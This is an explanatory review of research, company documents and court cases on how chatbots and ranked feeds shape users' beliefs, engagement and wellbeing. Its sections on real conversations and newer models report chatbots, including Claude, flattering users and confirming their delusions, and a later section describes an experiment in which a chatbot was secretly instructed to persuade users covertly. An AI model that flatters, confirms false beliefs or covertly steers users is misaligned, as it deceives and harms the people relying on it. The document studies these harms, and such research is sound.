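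The most effective reply also did the least damage to the app's reputation, so a company that tested these replies for both engagement and complaints would probably keep it. Similarly, a company might prefer Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern to the aggressive one.

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages, which was close to zero with the neutral reply. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds. In a second experiment, the curiosity effect appeared after both 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so it doesn't seem to require a long relationship. But participants said goodbye only once, and someone who hears the same line every night may learn to ignore it.

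### What researchers found in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used other Claude models to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and to summarise them without revealing private messages. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

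About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions, such as sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

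Users usually suggested the false belief themselves and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude agreed, and they built on its answer. The researchers describe users who developed elaborate theories that they were being watched, while Claude treated everyday events as proof.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users acted against their own values did not, probably because many of these users expressed regret. This is evidence from real users that approval can reward harmful replies, as Williams and colleagues assumed in their simulation. It is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker replies.

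Training on user approval doesn't necessarily make a model worse when developers combine it with other goals. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful agreement or excessive control over the user's decisions. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the share that showed these behaviours, which suggests that the preference model didn't encourage them much but didn't prevent them either.

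The rates from real conversations are rough estimates. More than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" would count as close to "severe". The researchers also couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, and they think they missed some of the actual harm, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

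*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from a much more troubled group. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The logs can't show how common such conversations are among ordinary users.

### How newer models behave

Most of the evidence concerns models from 2025. Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August of that year, according to a preprint of their study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). About 60% of the Claude conversations in December used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

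*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides somewhat newer evidence, from an experiment with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o and a comparison with other models. It found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time on measures of flattery and agreement. The ratings came from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, and may not match what people would regard as flattery. The lack of a trend also doesn't establish that companies have solved the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these studies don't show how often those models flatter users.

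## Company documents, regulators and court cases

Most of what the public knows about the flattering GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI, which ran the tests and chose what to publish. Companies that run feeds and shops can likewise try a change on millions of customers without recruiting anyone, follow the results for months and keep them private. Outsiders usually learn of these results only when an employee leaks them or a court orders the company to hand them over.

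Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company knew and intended, and they occasionally include effects that outsiders could not have measured. But leakers and lawyers look for the most damaging material, so the documents that become public are a poor guide to the effect on the average user. In court cases, a complaint contains one side's allegations, and companies often pay to settle without admitting them. A jury's verdict is a finding, but only on the questions the jury was asked, and a higher court can overturn it.

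### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than such interaction, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

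Facebook assigned points to each kind of response and ranked posts to maximize the total. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a fuller reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Facebook told CNN that it had tested several versions, and that the change was not a "sea change" because it had already counted likes, comments and shares.

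Later that year, the publisher BuzzFeed had a hit with a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted them all as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before adjustments. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work underperform. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own researchers also found publishers and political parties turning to outrage. They reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

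One Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents, so the estimate is weak evidence of the size of the effect. But it illustrates how ranking can change what people post, which most feed experiments miss.

In tests in August 2018, Facebook found that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But in the company's surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook had set out, at least in part, to improve people's wellbeing, but it judged the result largely by their behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz report the direction of these changes but not their size, so they are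 hard to compare with effects from published experiments.

### What later changes to the weights did

The angry emoji attracted particular criticism. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook had cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018 and later cut it to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before (Nieman Lab, 2021).

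The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that all the emoji reactions had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that engineers had to give the new reactions some weight and changed it as they learned more. Both are right that Facebook did not single out anger for extra points, and most of the extra points would have gone to posts that people loved. But the data scientists were worried about the minority of posts that made many people angry, and a total across all posts doesn't show those. The angry emoji's rarity may also explain why activity on Facebook did not fall when the company removed the emoji's weight.

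Zuckerberg was more reluctant to change what Facebook called "downstream MSI", a prediction that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions (MSI). The memo is good evidence of his priorities, but it doesn't show how much misinformation the wider change would have prevented.

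Facebook replied that divisions in society were growing long before it existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any system of this kind, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits, as critics had argued.

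### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a paid membership that renews automatically. It alleged that Amazon had led about 35 million people to enrol without realising it, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The disputed designs included the choice of delivery options, the sign-up for Prime Video and a page offering Prime during checkout (Dabo, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices*).

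Leaving was harder because customers had to go through several screens, turn down special offers and confirm their decision more than once. Amazon staff reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem (IBTimes UK, *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*). In 2022 Business Insider reported from internal documents that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process in 2017. That figure would include both people who gave up and people who accepted an offer and were glad to stay.

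The FTC also obtained remarks by Amazon executives and employees. One called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world", and another described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". These remarks are strong evidence that people inside the company knew about unwanted subscriptions, but they don't show how many of the 35 million had enrolled by mistake.

Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. He also rejected several of Amazon's defences, including the claim that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The trial began on 22 September 2025 and the two sides settled on its fourth day, so the jury never decided whether the screens had deceived people. Amazon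 agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, without admitting or denying the allegations. In PBS News' *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*, a spokesman said that the company and its executives had always followed the law and that Amazon worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

Customers who had joined through one of the disputed screens could get an automatic refund of up to $51 if they had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Under this rule, low use counted as a sign that someone had never wanted the membership. This is a sensible inference, although some people forget about things they chose to pay for.

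Amazon must now state Prime's price and renewal terms clearly and let people cancel by the same method they used to join, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement*. Hiding information and making it laborious to refuse were among the most effective dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. If Amazon published Prime sign-ups and cancellations from before and after these changes, researchers could test the effects of both techniques on real purchases at a very large scale.

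### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. So when the case of a 20-year-old woman named Kaley went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, her lawyers blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube rather than the posts on them. They argued that she had become addicted as a child and that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end, encouraged longer and less intentional use. The companies repeatedly objected that this evidence was about content. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, because an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if they want to see what comes next.

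The evidence included an internal message in which someone at Instagram wrote "We're basically pushers", according to a campaign group's post quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The message suggests that at least one person there thought the product was addictive, but it doesn't show how strongly any feature affects users.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, the rest. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, according to the Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). This finding allowed it to add punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google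 liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

A "substantial factor" need not be the only or main cause, and the jury was judging the harm to one person. Its finding is compatible with the trials in which leaving Facebook or Instagram improved users' emotional state only slightly on average, because a small average effect can include severe harm to a few people. Those trials also studied adults, whereas Kaley began using the apps as a child.

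Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", quoted in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). YouTube argued that it was not a social media platform. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. The appeals could decide whether Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech protects features that organise and recommend other people's posts. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits.

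Kaley's case was a *bellwether*, one of a few that courts try first to help both sides judge the rest. Another plaintiff, a boy from Florida known as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta in July, days before jury selection, after settling with Google, TikTok and Snap. Meta paid him nothing. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta had argued that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged only 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook.

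Each side tries to settle or drop the cases it expects to lose, so jury verdicts are a poor estimate of how many users have been harmed. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by the Daily Journal, said he would not give much weight to any bellwether outcome until the appeal courts had ruled. Judge Kuhl scheduled trials for three more plaintiffs from 28 October.

### Meta's settlements with public bodies

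Public authorities brought separate cases. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a $375 million penalty. Meta disagreed and said it would appeal. In another case, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube paid a Kentucky school district about $27 million, avoiding a trial due in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*.

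A much larger trial opened in Oakland, California, in August. The states suing Meta alleged that it had deliberately designed features to addict children, hidden this from the public and collected data on under-13s without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profits before safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so this jury reached no finding either.

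Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if other large social media companies adopt the same safety features, so the headline figure of $17 billion is a maximum (MLex, 2026). Adults who left Facebook or Instagram in the deactivation trials mostly moved to other apps, so limits on Meta alone might lead many teenagers to do the same.

Under the settlement, teenagers will have a default limit of 120 minutes a day across Instagram and Facebook, and the apps will block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also offer them clear options to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. The California Attorney General adds that only a parent can lift the overnight block, and that an independent auditor will check compliance. The terms still needed the court's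 approval when the states announced them in August. Meta said the terms would set a new standard for the industry and urged TikTok and YouTube to follow, the Daily Journal reported.

The adults studied in *Digital Addiction* chose their own time limits and could often extend them. A default set by a court settlement may have a very different effect on a 15-year-old, who can also open another app. Researchers could learn a lot about that effect if Meta introduced the limits in randomly chosen areas first and shared the results.

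### Europe, Australia and X

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, particularly to children. TikTok rejected this description of its platform and said it would challenge the findings. The finding is not a verdict, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides. It also concerns whether TikTok assessed and reduced the risks, which the Commission can judge without estimating how much time each feature adds to people's use of the app.

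US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October 2026, but these cases are at an early stage and their claims are still only allegations.

Australia has proposed making feeds chronological unless users opt in to algorithmic ones, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* Other reports describe the proposal as a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds, which would probably have much less effect, since most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had kept the default feed. Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer feeds without algorithms but always engage less with them. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram supports the claim about engagement, but lower engagement doesn't show whether people miss the time they no longer spend there.

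X did not respond to 404 Media's questions about the August audit of its feed (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, did. He admitted that the company knew angry replies spread ragebait, and said that the bonus for replies to friends' posts had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

His admission is unusually direct evidence of what a company knew. The tenfold reduction is harder to assess, because he did not explain how X defined or measured ragebait. The audit can't test his claim either, because it used feeds from before the change.

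## From effects in studies to effects on a population

In June 2024 *Nature* ran two commentaries on online misinformation in the same issue. According to Scientific American, one called it an even bigger threat to democracy than people thought. The other, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), argued that most people see very little of it. Researchers can accept the same experiments and still disagree like this, because an experiment rarely measures how many people an influence reaches in ordinary life, how long it lasts there, or how it changes what everyone else reads.

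### Reach, effect and persistence

A simple calculation links a study's result to a population:

population effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that persists

Suppose a campaign builds a chatbot that raises support for its candidate by 3 percentage points among the people who talk to it. If 10% of voters use it and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 0.1 points, or 10,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. These numbers are invented, and the table varies them one at a time.

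| Case | Reached | Effect | Persists | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 3 pp | 1/3 | 0.10 pp |
| Nothing fades | 10% | 3 pp | All | 0.30 pp |
| More persuasive chatbot | 10% | 10 pp | 1/3 | 0.33 pp |
| Everyone talks to it | 100% | 3 pp | 1/3 | 1.00 pp |
| Hardly anyone talks to it | 1% | 3 pp | 1/3 | 0.01 pp |

The three terms are multiplied together, so the one that varies most in practice affects the result most. Here, better persistence can at most triple the result, while reach can raise it tenfold or cut it to almost nothing.

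Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured all three terms in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points immediately, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. To measure reach, they ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Multiplying 0.9% by the lasting 5 points gives an average effect of about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advert.

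The estimated cost per persuaded voter depends heavily on guesses about how much of an effect measured in a study would remain in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a campaign video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the 1% figure for adverts and assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. On those assumptions, adverts cost $100 per persuaded voter and chatbots $48 to $74. With the experts' median answer, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

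Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, replaced some of this guesswork with a field experiment. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Five weeks later, the subject had come up with only a third of this group, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to everyone's app. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject in eight weeks.

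Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation changed opinions by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of covert persuasion changed them by 0.034 SD. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effect was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion.

Limited reach explains only part of this tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.068 SD. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, it was about 0.14 SD, which suggests some of the effect had faded for the others. This comparison is rough, because participants chose when to discuss such subjects. The remaining gap, between 0.14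 and 0.36 SD, is probably because the covert message was weaker. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The argument that AI persuasion reaches few people hardly applies to ranked feeds, because a platform can show one to everyone who doesn't opt out. About three-quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using a ranked feed at the start.

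How much persistence matters depends on the outcome. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give real money to charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the first donation. A change of opinion about a candidate, however, has to last until people vote to affect the election.

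### The case that influence is usually small

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are far less gullible than we tend to think. Anyone who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit, so humans evolved to check claims against what they already believe and judge whether the speaker is competent and honest. In Mercier's view, most attempts at mass persuasion therefore fail unless they suit what the audience already wants or believes.

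Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply this argument to elections in *Don't Panic Yet*. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but tended to be too sceptical of true news. They also argue that using AI to produce more misinformation need not increase how much people consume, because the main limit is attention. Voters already receive more election messages than they can read, and people who want misinformation can easily find it.

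Mercier's argument works best for claims that people can recognise and question. It applies less well to a feed's ranking or a pre-ticked box, which contain no claim. People also judge claims partly by the source's record, so they may trust a chatbot too much on politics because it has been reliable about recipes and spreadsheets. Simon and Altay themselves expect people to trust chatbots more as they become more accurate. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD) than on those who didn't (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

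Budak and colleagues base their case on how unevenly people see harmful material. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users had 1,000 such exposures in the same proportions, the average would be one link per person, but ten people would see 80 links each and the other 990 would see about one for every five people.

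Large totals can mislead in a similar way. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before that election, but the posts were only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues add that the heaviest consumers of such material usually seek it out, as the audits of YouTube also suggested.

Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, also found little sign of harm to most people. In two large American panels with records of online activity, social media use was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett didn't assign people to use social media, so some other factor that affected their use might have hidden an effect.

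Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of its influence outside studies. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt very large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. If an AI campaign had shifted the vote by 0.1 points in a national election, nobody could tell from the result.

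Open persuasion may also drive users away. Even the covert instructions in Velez and colleagues' experiment made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. More forceful persuasion would probably be easier to detect.

### The case that small effects matter

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments on X, a week of changed exposure to hostile posts moved warmth towards the other party by 2 to 2.5 points out of 100. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization* draws the more worrying conclusion that shifts of this size, applied to millions of users over months or years, would add up to much more hostility. Having more users increases the number of people affected but not the average effect, which could grow over time only if the effects accumulate.

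Suppose a feed lowers warmth by 2 points each week, and a fraction r of the accumulated change carries over to the next week. The total eventually settles at

total change = 2 / (1 − r)

If a third carries over, the total is 3 points, but if nine-tenths does, it is 20. Researchers have not measured how much carries over for a feed, so two people can accept the same one-week result and make very different predictions.

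Most of the available evidence suggests that repeated exposure has a small total effect. In the eight-month trial of anti-Trump adverts, which barely affected turnout, voters saw an average of 754 adverts each. In their chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues also asked about basic income every week and found that the effect did not clearly grow. But people can ignore adverts, and most participants in the chatbot experiment heard its argument only a few times. We can't learn much from either study about the effect on somebody who spends an hour a day on a feed for ten years.

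Small effects can also decide close elections. If 0.1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 0.2 points. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, or about 0.01 points. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. However, rival campaigns can use the same methods and partly cancel each other out, and in a race as close as Florida's, almost any influence, including the weather, could have been decisive. A company that steered all its users in one direction would be more worrying, because its rivals might have no way to respond.

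An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. In the deactivation trial, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD on average. Everyone might have improved by that amount, or 6% of people might have improved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. Both would give the same average, and the spread of scores might differ by only a few per cent. Researchers can look for a vulnerable group by comparing subgroups, but only if they know which trait makes people vulnerable and the study includes enough people who have it.

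Rare harms can also affect many people on a large service. In Anthropic's analysis of its own chatbot, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have nearly 7,700 such conversations. These may be too few to affect public opinion much, but the problem could still be serious for the people in them.

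Budak and colleagues recommend measuring exposure at the extremes and holding platforms responsible for what happens there. They also warn that their evidence comes mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and that misinformation may do more harm elsewhere. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading material, but only 13% of that time went on content from outside the United States.

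### How ranking changes what people write

The calculation above counts only people an influence reaches directly. A ranking algorithm gives some posts more readers, likes and replies than others, and people may learn to write more of whatever does well. That would change what everyone can read, including people who use a chronological feed.

In 2021 William Brady and colleagues reported evidence of such learning in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. The effect was small. Doubling the feedback on outraged tweets predicted about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Participants in simulated social networks also learned to post more outrage when it earned them more likes, so angry news and angry users probably don't fully explain the pattern on Twitter.

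Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment" in which posts that spread well gradually become more common. Clementson argues that this could seriously damage the supply of information even if short experiments find mixed effects on readers' opinions. The article is a commentary on how the damage could happen, so the size of the damage remains unknown. Budak and colleagues also note that social media could lead news producers to publish more sensational or partisan material.

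Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds can't detect this effect. Suppose Facebook gave half its users a chronological feed and left the other half with the ranked one. Both halves would read posts by the same writers. If those writers posted less angrily because ranking now rewarded anger less, both halves would see the improvement, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, calculates how much such a test can miss when people respond to their friends' posts. Imagine a feature that directly makes each user write 0.05 more posts a day. If all of a user's friends write one more post each, the user writes f more. When everybody has the feature, friends keep prompting each other, and the increase adds up to

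0.05 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 0.05 / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, the full increase is 0.10 posts a day. If a company tests the feature on a random half of its users, those with the feature write 0.075 more posts a day, and those without it write 0.025 more because of their friends. The test therefore shows a difference of 0.05, half the full increase. If f were 0.9, it would show a tenth of the full increase. Running the test for longer doesn't help, because friends influence both groups alike.

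This result is for networks in which people have similar numbers of friends, and the model covers how much people post, not how angry or accurate their posts are. For outrage or misinformation, the real value of f could be close to zero, in which case ordinary experiments would miss very little.

### Errors that inflate or shrink the estimates

Researchers who study persuasion usually pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then ask their opinion right afterward. Few people give a campaign that much attention at home. Participants may also guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested this in 2019 by telling some survey participants the expected result, which barely changed their answers. Forced attention is therefore probably a bigger problem than participants trying to please researchers, at least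 in surveys of that kind.

Feed experiments more often understate the effect. Suppose years of use have moved people's attitudes by 0.2 SD, and a tenth of that change wears off in the first six weeks away from the feed. A six-week trial would then measure only 0.02 SD.

An experiment underestimates the effect of seeing a message if some people in the treatment group miss it, and underestimates it further if some in the control group see it. If 80% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group see the message, the difference between the groups reflects only half of its effect on someone who sees it. Researchers can correct for this only if they know who in each group saw the message.

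Because the errors run in different directions, comparing headline results can exaggerate how much more powerful chatbots are than feeds. The chatbot experiments mostly measure the effect of a strong, new exposure on people who had agreed to it, while the feed experiments measure the effect of a modest change to something people had used for years.

### Studies that could narrow the dispute

Researchers could detect effects on what people write by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same feed. In Trencséni's model with f at 0.5, a test on groups that contain 90% of their members' friendships would capture about 91% of the full effect, compared with 50% for a test that assigns users individually. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a trial of this approach on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The researchers tested the same change in two simultaneous experiments,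 one assigning individual users and the other assigning clusters of users who interact with each other.

The drawback is lower precision, because people in the same group resemble each other. If 1% of the variation in an outcome lies between groups, a million users in groups of 1,000 provide about as much information as 91,000 independent users. A large platform would still have plenty of data, but most outside researchers could not run an experiment of that size.

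Another approach is to change the rewards that writers receive. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) studied an experiment that randomly increased engagement with some users' posts, and estimated that more engagement led people to spend more time on the platform over the next two weeks. They caution that the size of the effect is hard to estimate because people value attention differently. Srinivasan (2023) used more than two billion Reddit posts to study how sudden attention affects what people produce afterwards. An experiment like the one Mummalaneni et al. studied could reward only hostile or only friendly posts and measure what people wrote months later.

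To find out whether small effects accumulate, researchers could assign some people to a feed for a month and others for a year, then survey each group the same length of time after its assignment ends. They could also oversample heavy users and people with previous mental health problems, since a representative sample includes few of either. Budak and colleagues call on platforms to share data on such users and to run experiments with outside researchers.

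For chatbots, the most useful missing number is how often persuasion could occur in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. People asked for advice on how to vote in about 1 conversation in 10,000. Repeating these counts before each election would show whether such conversations are becoming more common, though outsiders would need to check a company's figures on its own chatbot.

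Some of this work has begun. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of a continuously updated review of trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. It will mainly improve estimates of the effect on those reached, which is already the best-measured term. Australia has proposed making feeds chronological unless users opt in to ranked ones. If that becomes law, researchers could study the effect on the supply of posts by comparing how Australians' posts change with how posts change in similar countries that keep ranked feeds.
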